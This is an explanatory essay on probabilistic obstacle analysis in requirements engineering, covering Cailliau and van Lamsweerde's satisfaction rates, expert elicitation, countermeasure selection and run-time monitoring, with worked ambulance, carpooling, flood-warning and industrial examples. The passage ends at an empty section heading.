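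The lowest rate also depends on how finely the analyst distinguishes states. The busy period includes snowy days, and some snowy days include moments when no ambulance is free. Splitting a state into more specific ones can lower the minimum but never raise it, even though the service itself hasn't changed.

Maintain goals have a more serious problem because they are, in effect, pass/fail again. One such goal is that the water level always stays above a mark. In any one state, the level is either above the mark or not, so the probability is either 1 or 0. If the system can enter a state with low water, however rarely, the goal has a rate of 0. Cailliau observes that the rate is often 0 for this reason.

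Cailliau proposes requiring only that the water stay above the mark for the next 30 minutes. This does not help, because the 30 minutes include the present moment. The thesis translates "for 2 seconds" as now, one second from now and two seconds from now. If the water is already low, the new goal also has a probability of 0.

One goal that would work is that whenever the water is above the mark, it stays there for the next 30 minutes. Another of Cailliau's examples, that the pool should not be hotter than 54°C for more than 20 minutes, also works because it allows short lapses.

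### Do the rules still hold for worst-case rates?

The new definition makes it safer to multiply the probabilities of stages that follow one another. Suppose that, from any state, the service has a probability of at least 0.98 of allocating an ambulance in time, and the allocated ambulance has a probability of at least 0.947 of arriving in time. The second minimum applies whatever state the system is in after allocation, so the chance that both stages succeed is at least 0.98 × 0.947, even if the same conditions slow down both.

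This argument does not work for subgoals that must hold at the same time, such as starting the motor and opening the valve. If each has a minimum probability of 0.9, the probability that both hold could be as low as 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 in some state, so the safe minimum is 0.8 rather than the product, 0.81. The true minimum can also be well above the product, for instance if the motor is least reliable in one state and the valve in another.

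When a goal is refined by cases, its lowest rate is the lower of the rates for its two cases. Cailliau's thesis keeps the ordinary rule, a weighted average, which gives the wrong quantity. If the service mobilises ambulances at their stations with a rate of 0.995 and those on the road with a rate of 0.98, the lowest rate for mobilisation is 0.98, while the weighted average is 0.989. Using 0.98 lowers the result for the top goal from 92.8% to 91.9%.

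These results are true minimums only if the inputs are worst-case rates. The ambulance inputs are averages, such as the share of all mobilised ambulances that get stuck in traffic, so the 92.8% is an estimate of an average. A service that also wants to protect people who call during the rush hour could set a separate target for that period and calculate an average for it alone. This would also remove any dependence between obstacles that arises only because both are more common in the rush hour.

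## Where do the probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

The 92.8% computed for the ambulance service depends on about a dozen estimates, such as the estimate that 2% of ambulances get stuck in traffic. The estimates in that example are hypothetical. In a real project, analysts need one for every leaf obstacle. They can take them from the service's records, from databases of equipment failures or from people who know the work. If they have none of these, they can count the behaviours that the goals' formulas allow.

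### Records and reliability databases

Records are the best source of probabilities for obstacles that the existing service already encounters. For example, a dispatch centre that logs cancelled mobilisations can count them. But logs don't contain failure rates for devices the service hasn't bought yet, and some obstacles leave no record, such as a crew overlooking an order on its screen. Cailliau adds that data may be too expensive to collect, or may not exist because the system is the only one of its kind.

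For equipment, analysts can use contractors' specification sheets and published reliability databases, which cover fields from aerospace to nuclear power and sometimes give ranges instead of single rates. But these rates come from other equipment in other conditions. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde explain their treatment of uncertainty with a fire-alarm example that draws partly on a 1991 military handbook on electronic equipment and a 1985 review of data on fires at nuclear power plants. A recent smoke detector in an office building may well fail at a different rate.

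### Counting possible behaviours

Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues, in *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* (2018), propose a method for projects with no data. They apply it to goal conflicts, which are conditions under which otherwise compatible goals cannot all hold. An obstacle is the special case with only one goal.

Their main example is a mine pump with three yes/no facts: whether the water is high, whether there is methane, and whether the pump is on. One goal is that when the water is high, the pump is on at the next moment, to prevent flooding. Another is that when there is methane, the pump is off at the next moment, to prevent an explosion. If high water and methane occur together, the pump can't satisfy both goals.

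Three yes/no facts have 8 combinations, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible sequences of two moments. Six combinations avoid the conflict and two produce it, so the conflict first arises at the second moment in 6 × 2 = 12 sequences, which gives a likelihood of 12/64, or about 19%. For longer sequences, the method leaves out those that contradict what is known about the pump, and a program counts sequences of up to 1,000 moments.

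The count gives every sequence the same weight, so the resulting probability is not an observed frequency. In the two-moment case, this assumes that methane is present half the time, whereas a real mine might have it on one day a year. The result also depends on how the engineer describes the system. If the model had two methane sensors and a signal from either counted as methane, methane would be present in three quarters of the combinations instead of half, although the air in the mine would be the same.

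The counts can mislead even when they are used only to rank conflicts. The mine pump has a second conflict, which starts with high water, no methane and the pump on. A moment later, either the pump is off or there is both high water and methane. As the sequences get longer, the first conflict falls from 19% to almost 0, while the second settles at 6.2%. Degiovanni and colleagues therefore advise engineers to deal with the second conflict before the first.

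Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, found that the second conflict covers five situations. In four of them the pump is off just after the water was high, which violates the flooding goal on its own and so isn't a conflict between goals. The fifth is high water together with methane, which is the same as the first conflict. When Luo and colleagues counted only this fifth situation, the ranking reversed.

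The printed counts also use different rules for the two conflicts. For high water with methane, they include only sequences in which the conflict first occurs at the last moment. In most long sequences it has occurred earlier, so the share counted falls towards zero as sequences get longer. For the second conflict, they also include sequences in which it has occurred before. If both counts include such repeats, high water with methane occurs at the end of 22% of four-moment sequences and the second conflict at the end of 6%.

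Counting can still give engineers a rough order in which to work when they know nothing else, as Degiovanni and colleagues propose. But engineers should not enter the resulting figure as the rate of a leaf obstacle or compare it with a target of 95%.

### Asking experts

For many leaf obstacles, expert judgement is the only available source of probabilities. Cailliau recommends choosing experts who draw on different sources of knowledge, training them to understand the model, and keeping their original answers so others can check them later.

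If each expert gives a single number, the analyst has to average the numbers, and the choice of average affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks the main power supply fails in 10% of cases and the generator in 20%, while another thinks the reverse. Both believe the two fail together in 2% of cases. The arithmetic mean is 15% for each device, which gives 2.25% for a joint failure. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about 14% for each device, which gives the 2% on which the experts agree.

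The arithmetic mean works better when two faults never coincide and either one cuts the power. Both experts would put the total probability of a power cut at 30%. Taking the arithmetic mean for each fault gives the same total, 15% + 15%, while the geometric mean gives 28%. The geometric mean is also 0 whenever one expert answers 0%, whatever the others say.

### Ranges and test questions

A single probability doesn't show how sure the expert is of it. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde distinguish physical uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. The chance that a smoke detector is broken when a fire starts is an example of physical uncertainty, which better detectors reduce. Knowledge uncertainty is doubt about whether the estimate of that chance is right, and better data reduce it.

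Each expert is therefore asked for three values. For the broken smoke detector, the first expert gives 2.4%, 2.7% and 3%. This means the expert sees a 10% chance that the true rate is below 2.4%, a 50% chance that it is below 2.7%, and a 90% chance that it is below 3%. A computer can fit a probability distribution to these three points.

Experts differ in accuracy, so the analyst also asks them about quantities whose values are already known. In the fire-alarm example, the known failure rate of a temperature sensor is 4.4%. The first expert's range of 2.3% to 2.8% misses it, while the second's range of 4.1% to 5.2% includes it.

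Cooke's technique turns the answers into two scores. The calibration score is higher the more probable the expert considered the true values, and the information score is higher the narrower the expert's ranges. An expert needs both, since a range of 0% to 100% always contains the truth but is useless. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1:

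| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 45% |
| Second expert | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 55% |

The combined estimate for each obstacle is a weighted sum of the experts' estimates. The first expert keeps almost half the weight despite being far off on the temperature sensor. The example has only three test questions, and one miss in three is weak evidence that an expert is unreliable.

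The Mendel-Sheridan technique is a Bayesian alternative. It starts by assuming that every expert is unbiased, revises that assumption using their answers to the test questions, and uses the result to combine their other estimates. It can correct for an expert's habits, such as guessing too low. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde support both techniques and say it is still an open question which works better.

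### From uncertain estimates to an uncertain top goal

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde next use simulation to find out how uncertain the top goal's rate is. Heaven and Letier also used simulation, for response times, but here the program draws a rate for each leaf obstacle. With the first expert's estimate, for example, a random number of 0.5 gives the smoke detector a failure rate of 2.7%, and 0.9 gives 3%. The program then uses a binary decision diagram to compute the top goal's rate from each set of draws, and the results form a distribution of possible rates.

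Drawing each rate separately assumes that errors in the estimates are unrelated, but an optimistic expert will probably underestimate many obstacles at once. Suppose ten obstacles each lower the goal's rate, and each reduction is uncertain by about 1 percentage point. The total reduction is uncertain by about √10 ≈ 3.2 points if the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel, but by about 10 points if they all go the same way. The simulated distribution can therefore be much too narrow.

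Cailliau and van Lamsweerde summarise the distribution with two measures. The violation uncertainty is the chance that the goal misses its required satisfaction rate, which the program estimates as the share of simulated rates below it. The uncertainty spread depends on how far below they are. If x₁ to xₖ are the k simulated rates that miss the requirement, the spread is

US(G) = √( ((x₁ − RSR(G))² + … + (xₖ − RSR(G))²) / k )

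For example, suppose the required rate is 95% and five simulations give 96%, 95.5%, 94%, 93% and 91%. Three of the five are below 95%, so the violation uncertainty is 60%. Those three miss by 1, 2 and 4 points, so the spread is √((1² + 2² + 4²)/3) ≈ 2.6 points.

In the fire-alarm example, people should evacuate the building in at least 98% of fires. The simulated rates all lie between about 80% and 90%, so the violation uncertainty is 100%, and the system needs changes even if the experts' most favourable estimates are right. To see which obstacles matter, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde repeat the simulation with one obstacle at a time and all the others set to zero. These are four of the results:

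| Only obstacle | Violation uncertainty | Uncertainty spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal about smoke | 100% | 1.96 points |
| Smoke detector broken | 100% | 0.76 points |
| Network down | 62% | 1.19 points |
| Smoke detector notices the fire too late | 16% | 0.03 points |

The goal allows failure in 2% of fires. Both experts' ranges for a broken smoke detector lie entirely above 2%, so more research on detectors is unlikely to change the conclusion, although the shortfall is small. The estimates for the network lie on both sides of 2%, so better data could show whether the network needs a backup.

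### Five paramedics in Brussels

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tried the technique on a model of the Brussels ambulance dispatching system, which Cailliau knew from working as a volunteer paramedic. The model has 47 leaf obstacles. They asked five experienced paramedics for the lowest, most likely and highest rate of each one. This is how often the paramedics thought that an ambulance is away from its station when the service allocates it:

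| Paramedic | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 30% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 15% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% | 10% |

The recorded rate is given as 50%. All five middle estimates are too low, and their average, 26%, is about half the recorded figure.

The study used real data, but the figures in the paper are "fictitious but realistic" to protect confidentiality. The table therefore illustrates how much experienced staff can disagree, but does not measure how much these five did.

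In Cailliau's thesis, five paramedics disagree even more about how often the ambulance's data terminal is switched off. One gives 67% as the most likely value, three give 0% and one gives 1%. The recorded rate is 33.3%, which falls outside all of their ranges. The arithmetic mean of their most likely values is 13.5% and the geometric mean is 0. Each paramedic might still be right about their own crew if some crews usually switch the terminal off and others never do. In that case, the service needs a larger sample of crews, and weighting these five estimates differently won't help much.

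All five also put two of the listed obstacles at exactly 0%. One was that a crew takes a mobilisation order meant for another ambulance, as happened in the London failures of 1992. A paramedic who has never seen this in 300 interventions has good evidence that it happens in less than about 1% of cases, since at a rate of 1% the chance of never seeing it would be only 5%. That doesn't show that it never happens. Cailliau says that these obstacles need further evaluation before anyone removes them from the model.

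Cailliau and van Lamsweerde made some allowance for overconfidence by treating the lowest and highest answers as the 10% and 90% points of the distribution and widening the range by a further 10%. They used the most likely value as the 50% point, which is correct only if the distribution is symmetrical. For the fifth paramedic's answers of 2%, 4% and 10%, the 50% point would be about 5%, not 4%, in a triangular distribution with those corners.

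The top goal was to resolve at least 95% of incidents, and it was certain to miss this target. Four obstacles were each more than 90% certain to push the rate below 95% without any help from the others:

- The service cancels the mobilisation.
- The data terminal is off.
- The ambulance is in a black spot.
- Nobody assigns an available hospital bed.

The first two were among the three obstacles with recorded rates, 13% and 33.3%, so the records alone would have been enough to identify them. When Cailliau repeated the analysis for the thesis with a revised model of 54 leaf obstacles, seven passed the 90% mark, and only the black spot was on both lists. Both the model and the estimates had changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

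The study also shows that the second measure, uncertainty spread, can be high even when the experts agree, because the formula measures distance from the target. If everyone agreed that terminals are off in exactly 33.3% of cases, this obstacle alone would leave the goal 28 points short, and its spread would be 28 points. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde take a low spread as a sign that the experts roughly agree, and for the 18 obstacles with a spread above 10 points they suggest asking more experts or refining the obstacle further. The width of the experts' combined range would be a better guide to where more data are needed.

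The study also doesn't show that scoring the paramedics made the estimates more accurate. It used all three recorded rates for the scoring, so none was left to test whether the weighted estimates were more accurate than a plain average.

### Obstacles that nobody listed

Better elicitation can't help with an obstacle that is missing from the model, because nobody asks the experts about it. The calculation in effect gives it a probability of zero. If the ambulance model omits a cause that makes 1% of otherwise successful responses late, the true rate is 0.928 × 0.99 = 91.9% instead of 92.8%. Under the standard rules, adding an obstacle can lower a goal's computed rate but never raise it, so omissions tend to make the computed rate too high. Other errors can make it too low, such as ignoring that a fast stage can make up for a slow one.

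The two uncertainty measures don't cover this problem either. The simulation varies only the rates of listed obstacles, so a goal can have a violation uncertainty of 0% and still miss its target because of an obstacle nobody thought of.

A case in Cailliau's thesis shows that a list of risks drawn up by professionals can be incomplete. IBA, a Belgian maker of proton therapy equipment, has a system for lifting the upper part of a particle accelerator, which weighs over 110 tons. Its engineers had already analysed how the system could fail and injure people. Cailliau and two IBA staff then worked through the safety goals one by one and found risks that the earlier analysis had missed. This is good evidence for searching goal by goal, but their list may have gaps too.

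For an existing service, an analyst can estimate the combined effect of obstacles missing from the model. Suppose the model predicts that 92.8% of ambulances arrive in time, but records show that only 90% do. If the other estimates are right, about 3% of the responses that should have succeeded according to the model fail for reasons outside it, because 0.90/0.928 ≈ 0.97. The analyst can add "other causes" as a leaf obstacle with this rate. For a planned system, the analyst can't calculate this rate until the system is in operation and has records.

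Missing obstacles can bias a comparison between designs if some designs have more of them than others. If every design has the same unlisted obstacle, all their rates fall by about the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. But people often know the weaknesses of one design better than those of another. Dispatchers who have used paper forms for decades have seen most of the ways they fail, while nobody has yet seen how a new automated system fails in daily use. The automated system will probably have more unlisted obstacles, so the comparison is likely to favour it.

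## How are the numbers used to choose countermeasures and adapt a running system?

When a goal model shows that a service will miss its target, an analyst can help decide which countermeasures to pay for by adding each candidate to the model as a new goal and recalculating the rate for the top goal. The change in that rate shows how much the candidate would help.

Countermeasures can differ greatly in their effect. In Cailliau's model of the pool for spent nuclear fuel, the top goal has a satisfaction rate of 81.74% before any countermeasure is added. A second pump that takes over when the first one fails would raise it to 94.94%. Software that requests water as soon as an alarm sounds, instead of leaving this to an operator, would raise it only to 81.77%.

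The figure for the second pump assumes it always works. If it worked in only 85% of the cases where the first pump failed, the top goal's satisfaction rate would be about 93%. Cailliau therefore calculates the rate twice, once for a countermeasure that never fails and once for one that always fails. If the two results are far apart, the analyst should look for obstacles to the countermeasure as well.

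### The lowest cost that meets the target

A service often needs several countermeasures at once. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde choose a set of them in two steps:

1. Find the lowest total cost at which some set brings the top goal up to its required satisfaction rate.
2. Among the sets with that cost, pick the one that gives the top goal the highest rate.

They leave out any set whose members contradict one another.

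Their example is a system that measures the depth and speed of a river and warns people living nearby of a flood. The warning goal has a required rate of 80%, and there are six possible countermeasures, each with a cost of 1. These are some of the results:

| Countermeasures | Cost | Rate for the warning goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| Pair A | 2 | 68% |
| Pair B | 2 | 72% |
| Pair C | 2 | 81% |
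| Pair C and two measures that rely on a camera | 4 | 77% |

No set with a cost below 2 reaches 80%, so the first step gives a minimum cost of 2. The second step then picks pair C.

This rule ignores any improvement beyond the target. If a set with a cost of 3 reached 95%, the rule would still pick pair C. That makes sense if 80% is good enough, but not if every further warning could save a life. Decision-makers could instead look at the best rate for each cost, as Heaven and Letier's search for Pareto-optimal designs lets them do.

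Using costs also brings back some of the subjective scores that the rates were meant to avoid. A countermeasure's cost reflects its effect on soft goals such as low power consumption, and if it affects several soft goals, the analyst combines the effects in a weighted sum.

### Why the choice is harder than packing a bag

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde compare the second step to the knapsack problem, in which someone wants to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag that can carry only a limited weight. Here the countermeasures are the items, their costs are the weights, and the improvements they make to the top goal's rate are the values.

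Unlike the values in a knapsack, these improvements can't simply be added together. Suppose a goal needs two subgoals that each succeed independently half the time, so the goal succeeds 25% of the time. Perfecting either subgoal alone adds 25 percentage points, but perfecting both adds 75. Two backups for the same device add less together than the sum of their separate improvements, because the second helps only when both the device and the first backup have failed.

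Adding a countermeasure can lower the rate. If the system has no other countermeasures, using a camera instead of the ultrasound sensor to measure the river's speed raises the rate for the warning goal from 52.3% to 58.1%. But adding the two camera measures to pair C lowers the rate from 81% to 77%, probably because the camera has obstacles of its own, such as noisy images, and pair C already deals with some of the problems the camera would solve.

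Cailliau proves that adding a valid countermeasure always raises the satisfaction rate of some top goal, but leaves interactions between countermeasures to future work. The flood example shows that the proof does not extend to sets of countermeasures.

The fast algorithms for the knapsack problem depend on adding the items' values, so they can't be applied directly to choosing countermeasures. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde try every set of countermeasures, which is practical for six countermeasures but not for many more. For larger problems, Cailliau suggests genetic algorithms, like the one Heaven and Letier used for the London model.

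### Observing obstacles in a running system

The best set of countermeasures depends on the obstacle rates, and experts' estimates of these rates may be wrong or go out of date. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore leave the final choice to the running system. Analysts list the obstacles and possible countermeasures in advance, but software counts how often each leaf obstacle occurs and changes the countermeasures when the top goal is not satisfied often enough.

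For each leaf obstacle, a program builds a small state machine from the obstacle's formula. The machine reads observations of the system one at a time and returns "true" once the obstacle has certainly occurred, "false" once it certainly has not, and "undecided" until then. A new copy of the machine starts at every observation to check whether the obstacle occurs from that moment on.

In the flood system, for example, one obstacle is that the air stays dusty for 2 seconds, which spoils the radar's depth readings. At one observation per second, this obstacle occurs when the air is dusty in three observations in a row. The letters in the table stand for states of the whole system.

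| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | B | C | C | A | A | C |
| Dusty air | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Result of the copy started in this second | true | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |

The copy that starts in second 0 returns "true" in second 2, after three dusty observations. The copy that starts in second 1 stays undecided until the air clears in second 3, and then returns "false".

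One copy in eight returns "true", which is 12.5%. But the method defines an obstacle's rate as its rate from the worst state, so the software counts each state separately. The obstacle occurred in 1 of 3 cases from state A and never from B or C, so its observed rate is 33%. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde report 50% because they count the copy from second 6 as undecided, although the air has cleared by second 7.

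The software then carries the observed rates up to the top goal with a binary decision diagram that the analysts prepared in advance.

Every five minutes, the software compares the top goal's rate with the required rate. If the goal's rate is too low, the software repeats the two-step selection with the observed rates. Each countermeasure has one procedure to switch it on and another to switch it off, and the software runs the ones it needs. If no set of countermeasures reaches the required rate, the software can choose the set that gives the highest rate or ask a person to step in.

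Cailliau describes a simulated run of the flood system. At 08:26 the ultrasound sensor began to fail more often, the warning goal fell below its required rate, and the system switched to the camera. At 09:21 the camera's images became too noisy, and the system switched back. To switch back sensibly, it needed an up-to-date failure rate for the ultrasound sensor, which it was not using at the time. A real system might have to keep both sensors running to measure that rate, and this would use more power.

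The software counts only listed obstacles, so a service could miss its target without triggering a change unless the software also counts late ambulances directly.

The worst-state definition can also cause the opposite error. Suppose traffic jams affect 10% of trips in the rush hour and 2% at night, while crews forget to report their status on 2% of trips in the rush hour and 10% at night. Either problem makes the goal fail. The goal is therefore met on 0.9 × 0.98 = 88% of trips in both periods, but the software combines the two worst rates and gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With a target of 85%, it would look for new countermeasures even though the service was meeting its target.

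### How many observations are enough?

If an obstacle occurs in two of the first four observations, its observed rate is 50%, but Cailliau calculates a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 99%. A system that reacted to such an uncertain estimate might replace a good countermeasure with a worse one.

The number of observations needed for a given accuracy is roughly

n = (1.96 / m)² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the expected rate and m is the margin of error, with 95% confidence. For an obstacle with a rate of about 20% and a margin of 1 percentage point, n is about 6,150. At one observation per second, that takes 1 hour and 42 minutes. Half an hour of observations gives a margin of about 1.8 points.

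These times are too short for two reasons. As Cailliau notes, the observations have to come from the state that determines the rate. If the system is in that state only 5% of the time, 1 hour and 42 minutes becomes 34 hours. The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, which is rarely true of observations one second apart. For example, a single 20-minute traffic jam produces 1,200 positive observations in a row.

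Taking the highest rate among many states makes the problem worse, because chance alone will push some observed rates up. Suppose an obstacle has a true rate of 10% in each of 20 states, and the software has 10 independent observations of each state. There is a 77% chance that at least one state will have an observed rate of 30% or more.

Waiting for more data makes the system slower to react. After thousands of observations, ten new ones hardly change the observed rate, even if conditions have changed completely. Cailliau suggests keeping only recent results, for example the last 100. The observed rate then adjusts quickly to changes, but its margin of error is about 8 percentage points for an obstacle with a rate of 20%.

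Cailliau's other suggestion is to start from the experts' estimates and update them with Bayes' theorem. For example, an expert's estimate of 20% might carry as much weight as 10 occurrences in 50 observations. Two occurrences in the next four observations would then raise the estimate to 12/54 = 22%, whereas those four observations alone would give 50%. This prevents hasty switching early on. However, the calculation treats the true rate as fixed, so the estimate's uncertainty keeps shrinking as data accumulate, even if the rate is drifting.

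The two-step selection adds to the risk of needless switching because it favours sets that only just meet the target. Pair C is 1 point above the required 80%, so a small chance fluctuation can make it look inadequate. In the simulated flood run, the warning goal fell below its required rate by chance at 08:47, but this lasted only 2 seconds, between two of the five-minute checks, so it did not trigger a switch. Switching only when the shortfall is larger than the margin of error would be a more reliable safeguard.

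### A simulated dispatch service in Brussels

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the whole procedure on a simulation of the Brussels ambulance service. They wrote dispatching software and a second program that simulated the crews and dispatchers, including driving the ambulances and pressing buttons on their data terminals. The simulation had 15 ambulances and up to 10 incidents at a time, and reached 100 incidents over 4 hours. The real service had about 25 ambulances and 250 incidents a day.

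They ran three scenarios:

- **Rush hour.** Traffic jams became more common. The system began to send another ambulance when the first was stuck, and it allowed more time for the trip from the scene to the hospital.
- **Calls on the road.** Crews prefer to return to their station between incidents during the day, so the required rate for not sending them straight to another incident rose from 50% at night to 80%. The system switched to a method of allocation that prefers ambulances at their stations.
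- **Forgotten buttons.** Late at night and early in the morning, crews often forgot to report their status. The system began to detect it automatically.

In each scenario, the goal fell below its required rate and rose above it again after the change. But allowing extra time for hospital trips in the rush hour relaxed the goal, which raised the computed rate without getting any patient to hospital sooner. In the second scenario, an ambulance at its station may be farther from the incident than one already on the road, and Cailliau and van Lamsweerde do not report how the change affected arrival times.

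The computing time was modest. The program took about 10 seconds to build 158 state machines before the simulation started, then checked 351 yes/no facts about the system every second. Each update took less than 50 milliseconds, according to Cailliau's thesis, which describes the same test with 109 state machines. Choosing countermeasures took about 2 minutes each time, or about 20 simulated minutes, because the simulation ran at ten times normal speed. In a real service the delay would be 2 minutes, which is acceptable for rush-hour traffic but too long for a sudden emergency.

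In the test, the parts worked together and ran fast enough for a model of this size. Running the formulas against a working program also exposed mistakes in the goal model, including missing conditions and unrealistic time limits.

The simulation is much weaker evidence that the method would improve a real service. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde wrote the dispatching software and the simulator and chose the scenarios, so they had anticipated every problem that arose and had a countermeasure for it. They also don't compare the results with a service that leaves the same countermeasures on all the time, so it isn't clear how much the switching saves.

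In 2019 Cailliau and van Lamsweerde published a 40-page journal version of the 11-page paper. It presents the same approach of monitoring obstacles, computing their effect on goals and switching countermeasures. The evaluation again uses parts of an ambulance dispatching system and does not add a trial in a working service.

### Monitoring assumptions instead of rates

A running system can also adapt without probabilities. In *Run-time Resolution of Uncertainty*, Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo record the doubtful assumptions behind a design as "claims" and let the system check whether they are true.

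Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean either at night, which saves energy costs, or when the flat is empty, which avoids tripping anyone. The designer prefers to save energy and assumes that nobody will trip over the robot at night because everyone will be asleep. Given this claim, cleaning at night is the better option. If the robot's sensors detect people walking about at night, the claim becomes false, the risk of tripping counts against night cleaning again, and the software recalculates which option is better.

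This takes much less work than estimating and counting obstacles, and the system can react as soon as a claim proves false. But a claim is pass/fail, so somebody has to decide whether one midnight trip to the kitchen makes it false, and the method can't represent an assumption that holds on 95% of nights. It suits assumptions that are clearly right or wrong, while counting obstacles is better for measuring how often something happens.

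Welsh and colleagues also applied their method to GridStix, an experimental flood-warning system on the River Ribble in England. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde based their flood example on the same system. In both methods, the system can choose only from options that somebody has prepared in advance.

Alrajeh, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde remove this restriction in *Adapting Requirements Models to Varying Environments*. When conditions change, their program looks for cases in which the old requirements would fail and learns from them how to revise the requirements, favouring the least costly changes. The revised requirements are correct for the new conditions as the model describes them, so that description must be accurate.

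## How well has the method been tested?

The ambulance example uses hypothetical inputs to show how the calculation works. In 2013, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also tried the obstacle calculation on a larger model, of a planned carpooling service whose software matches drivers who have empty seats with passengers going the same way. The top goal is that in at least 95% of cases, a passenger who requests a ride arrives at the destination. The model has 39 goals and 98 obstacles, 63 of them leaf obstacles.

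The two researchers and some colleagues estimated the probabilities from their own experience of carpooling. The estimates range from 0.1% for a fake ride offer to 10% for a traffic jam, and 40 of the 63 are 1% or lower. Even so, the computed satisfaction rate for the top goal is only 28%, because a ride can fail in so many ways.

Each of six leaf obstacles would on its own make the service miss its target. The last column of the table is a recalculation that treats each obstacle as a single event.

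| Obstacle | Estimated probability | Printed violation severity, in points | Severity as a single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver gets lost | 6% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Traffic jam | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ride request cancelled | 3% | 3.7 | −2.0 |
| Wrong contact information | 7% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Passenger late at pickup point | 6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Departure point confused | 3% | 0.9 | −2.0 |

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also report that 470 of the 1,953 possible pairs are critical, and that 63 of these contain none of the six critical obstacles above. These counts can't all be right, because the six obstacles appear in 357 pairs, and adding the other 63 gives 420 critical pairs, not 470.

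They recommend dealing with the six obstacles and the worst pairs first. That order is sensible, but most of the work would remain. If countermeasures eliminated all six, but each of the other 57 obstacles could still make a ride fail on its own, the service would complete at most about 56% of requested rides.

### One chance to get lost, or two?

Getting lost has a higher printed severity than getting stuck in traffic, even though it happens less often. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde explain that getting lost obstructs two goals, reaching the pickup point and reaching the drop-off point. The printed figure matches 0.95 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.066, so the calculation includes two independent chances of getting lost. With one chance, the severity would be 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

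The table of estimates lists only "driver got lost", so 6% could be either the probability of getting lost on each leg of the journey or the share of rides on which the driver gets lost at all. Counting two chances of getting lost is right in the first case, if getting lost on one leg doesn't affect the other, and counting one is right in the second.

The printed severity for cancelled requests is also consistent with counting that obstacle three times, and the severity for confused departure points with counting it twice. Neither would be critical if counted as a single event. If all 63 obstacles were single events and each could spoil a ride, the same estimates would give a rate of about 39% for the top goal instead of 28%.

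Cailliau repeated the study for the 2018 thesis with a revised model that separates getting lost from its cause. In this model, the driver's GPS is broken on 20% of rides. When it is broken, the driver gets lost on the way to the pickup point in 30% of cases and on the way to the drop-off point in 20%. The probability of getting lost before the pickup is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and its severity is 1 point. Over both legs, the driver gets lost on 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 8.8% of rides. Treating the legs as independent would give 9.8%, because some GPS failures would be counted twice.

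In the revised model, the service completes 37% of requested rides. Traffic jams, wrong contact information and late passengers are each critical on their own. Of the 2,415 pairs of obstacles, 206 are critical, and all but two of those 206 contain one of these three obstacles. Neither version of the study compares its result with records of actual rides.

### Proofs and computing time

The thesis evaluates the whole method for correctness, speed, applicability, utility and usability. For correctness, Cailliau offers proofs rather than comparisons with data. The main proof is meant to show that a goal's true rate is never lower than the computed rate. It assumes that the input estimates are right and that the model includes every obstacle, which nobody can guarantee for a real system.

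The proof also needs the obstacles to be independent, though the statement being proved omits this condition. If obstacles to a goal never occur together, multiplication makes the goal's rate slightly too high, so the result is no longer a safe estimate.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. For the carpooling model, the program took about a second to check all single obstacles and pairs, 3 seconds for sets of three and 30 seconds for sets of four. At that speed, sets of five would take about 7 minutes and sets of six more than an hour. A million simulations, used when the estimates themselves are uncertain, took less than 5 seconds for the Brussels ambulance model. They would take about 80 minutes for a model with 10,000 goals and 10,000 obstacles, but Cailliau doubts that models of this size arise in practice.

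### The industrial case at IBA

The only industrial case in the thesis is the system at IBA that lifts the upper part of a particle accelerator. Cailliau and two IBA staff turned a published classification of workplace injuries into a model with 220 safety goals. They removed the goals that didn't apply, such as avoiding transport accidents, and found 43 obstacles to the remaining 22.

IBA's engineers rated the likelihood of the obstacles from A ("frequent") to F ("incredible"). Cailliau converted the letters into probabilities, starting at 0.1 for A and dividing by ten at each step, down to 0.000001 for F. The top goal was to avoid injuries and illness caused by the lifting system. Its required rate was 99.99%, but its computed rate was 91.46%. Twelve obstacles were critical on their own.

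The calculation added little to the engineers' ratings. The target allows failure in only 0.01% of cases, so any obstacle rated C (0.1%) or higher is critical if it can cause an injury by itself. The two decimal places in 91.46% are also misleading because neighbouring ratings differ by a factor of ten.

The case also exposed a weakness in the top goal, which counts a minor injury from moving a 20 kg pillar and a death under the 110-ton yoke as one failure each. Cailliau reports that some of the critical obstacles would cause only minor injuries, and that IBA's risk matrix put these in a less serious category. Separate goals for minor and major injuries, each with its own target, would solve this, although Cailliau found the two difficult to separate.

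The engineers proposed 32 countermeasures, but Cailliau could not use the method to choose among them. IBA keeps adding countermeasures until the remaining risk is acceptable, and it assesses them all together, so there were no estimates of what each one would achieve.

The most useful result was the list of risks that IBA's earlier analysis had missed. It came from searching for obstacles goal by goal, which doesn't require probabilities. A second search by another method might also have found new risks, and no other team repeated IBA's usual analysis for comparison.

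### A 6% success rate in Brussels

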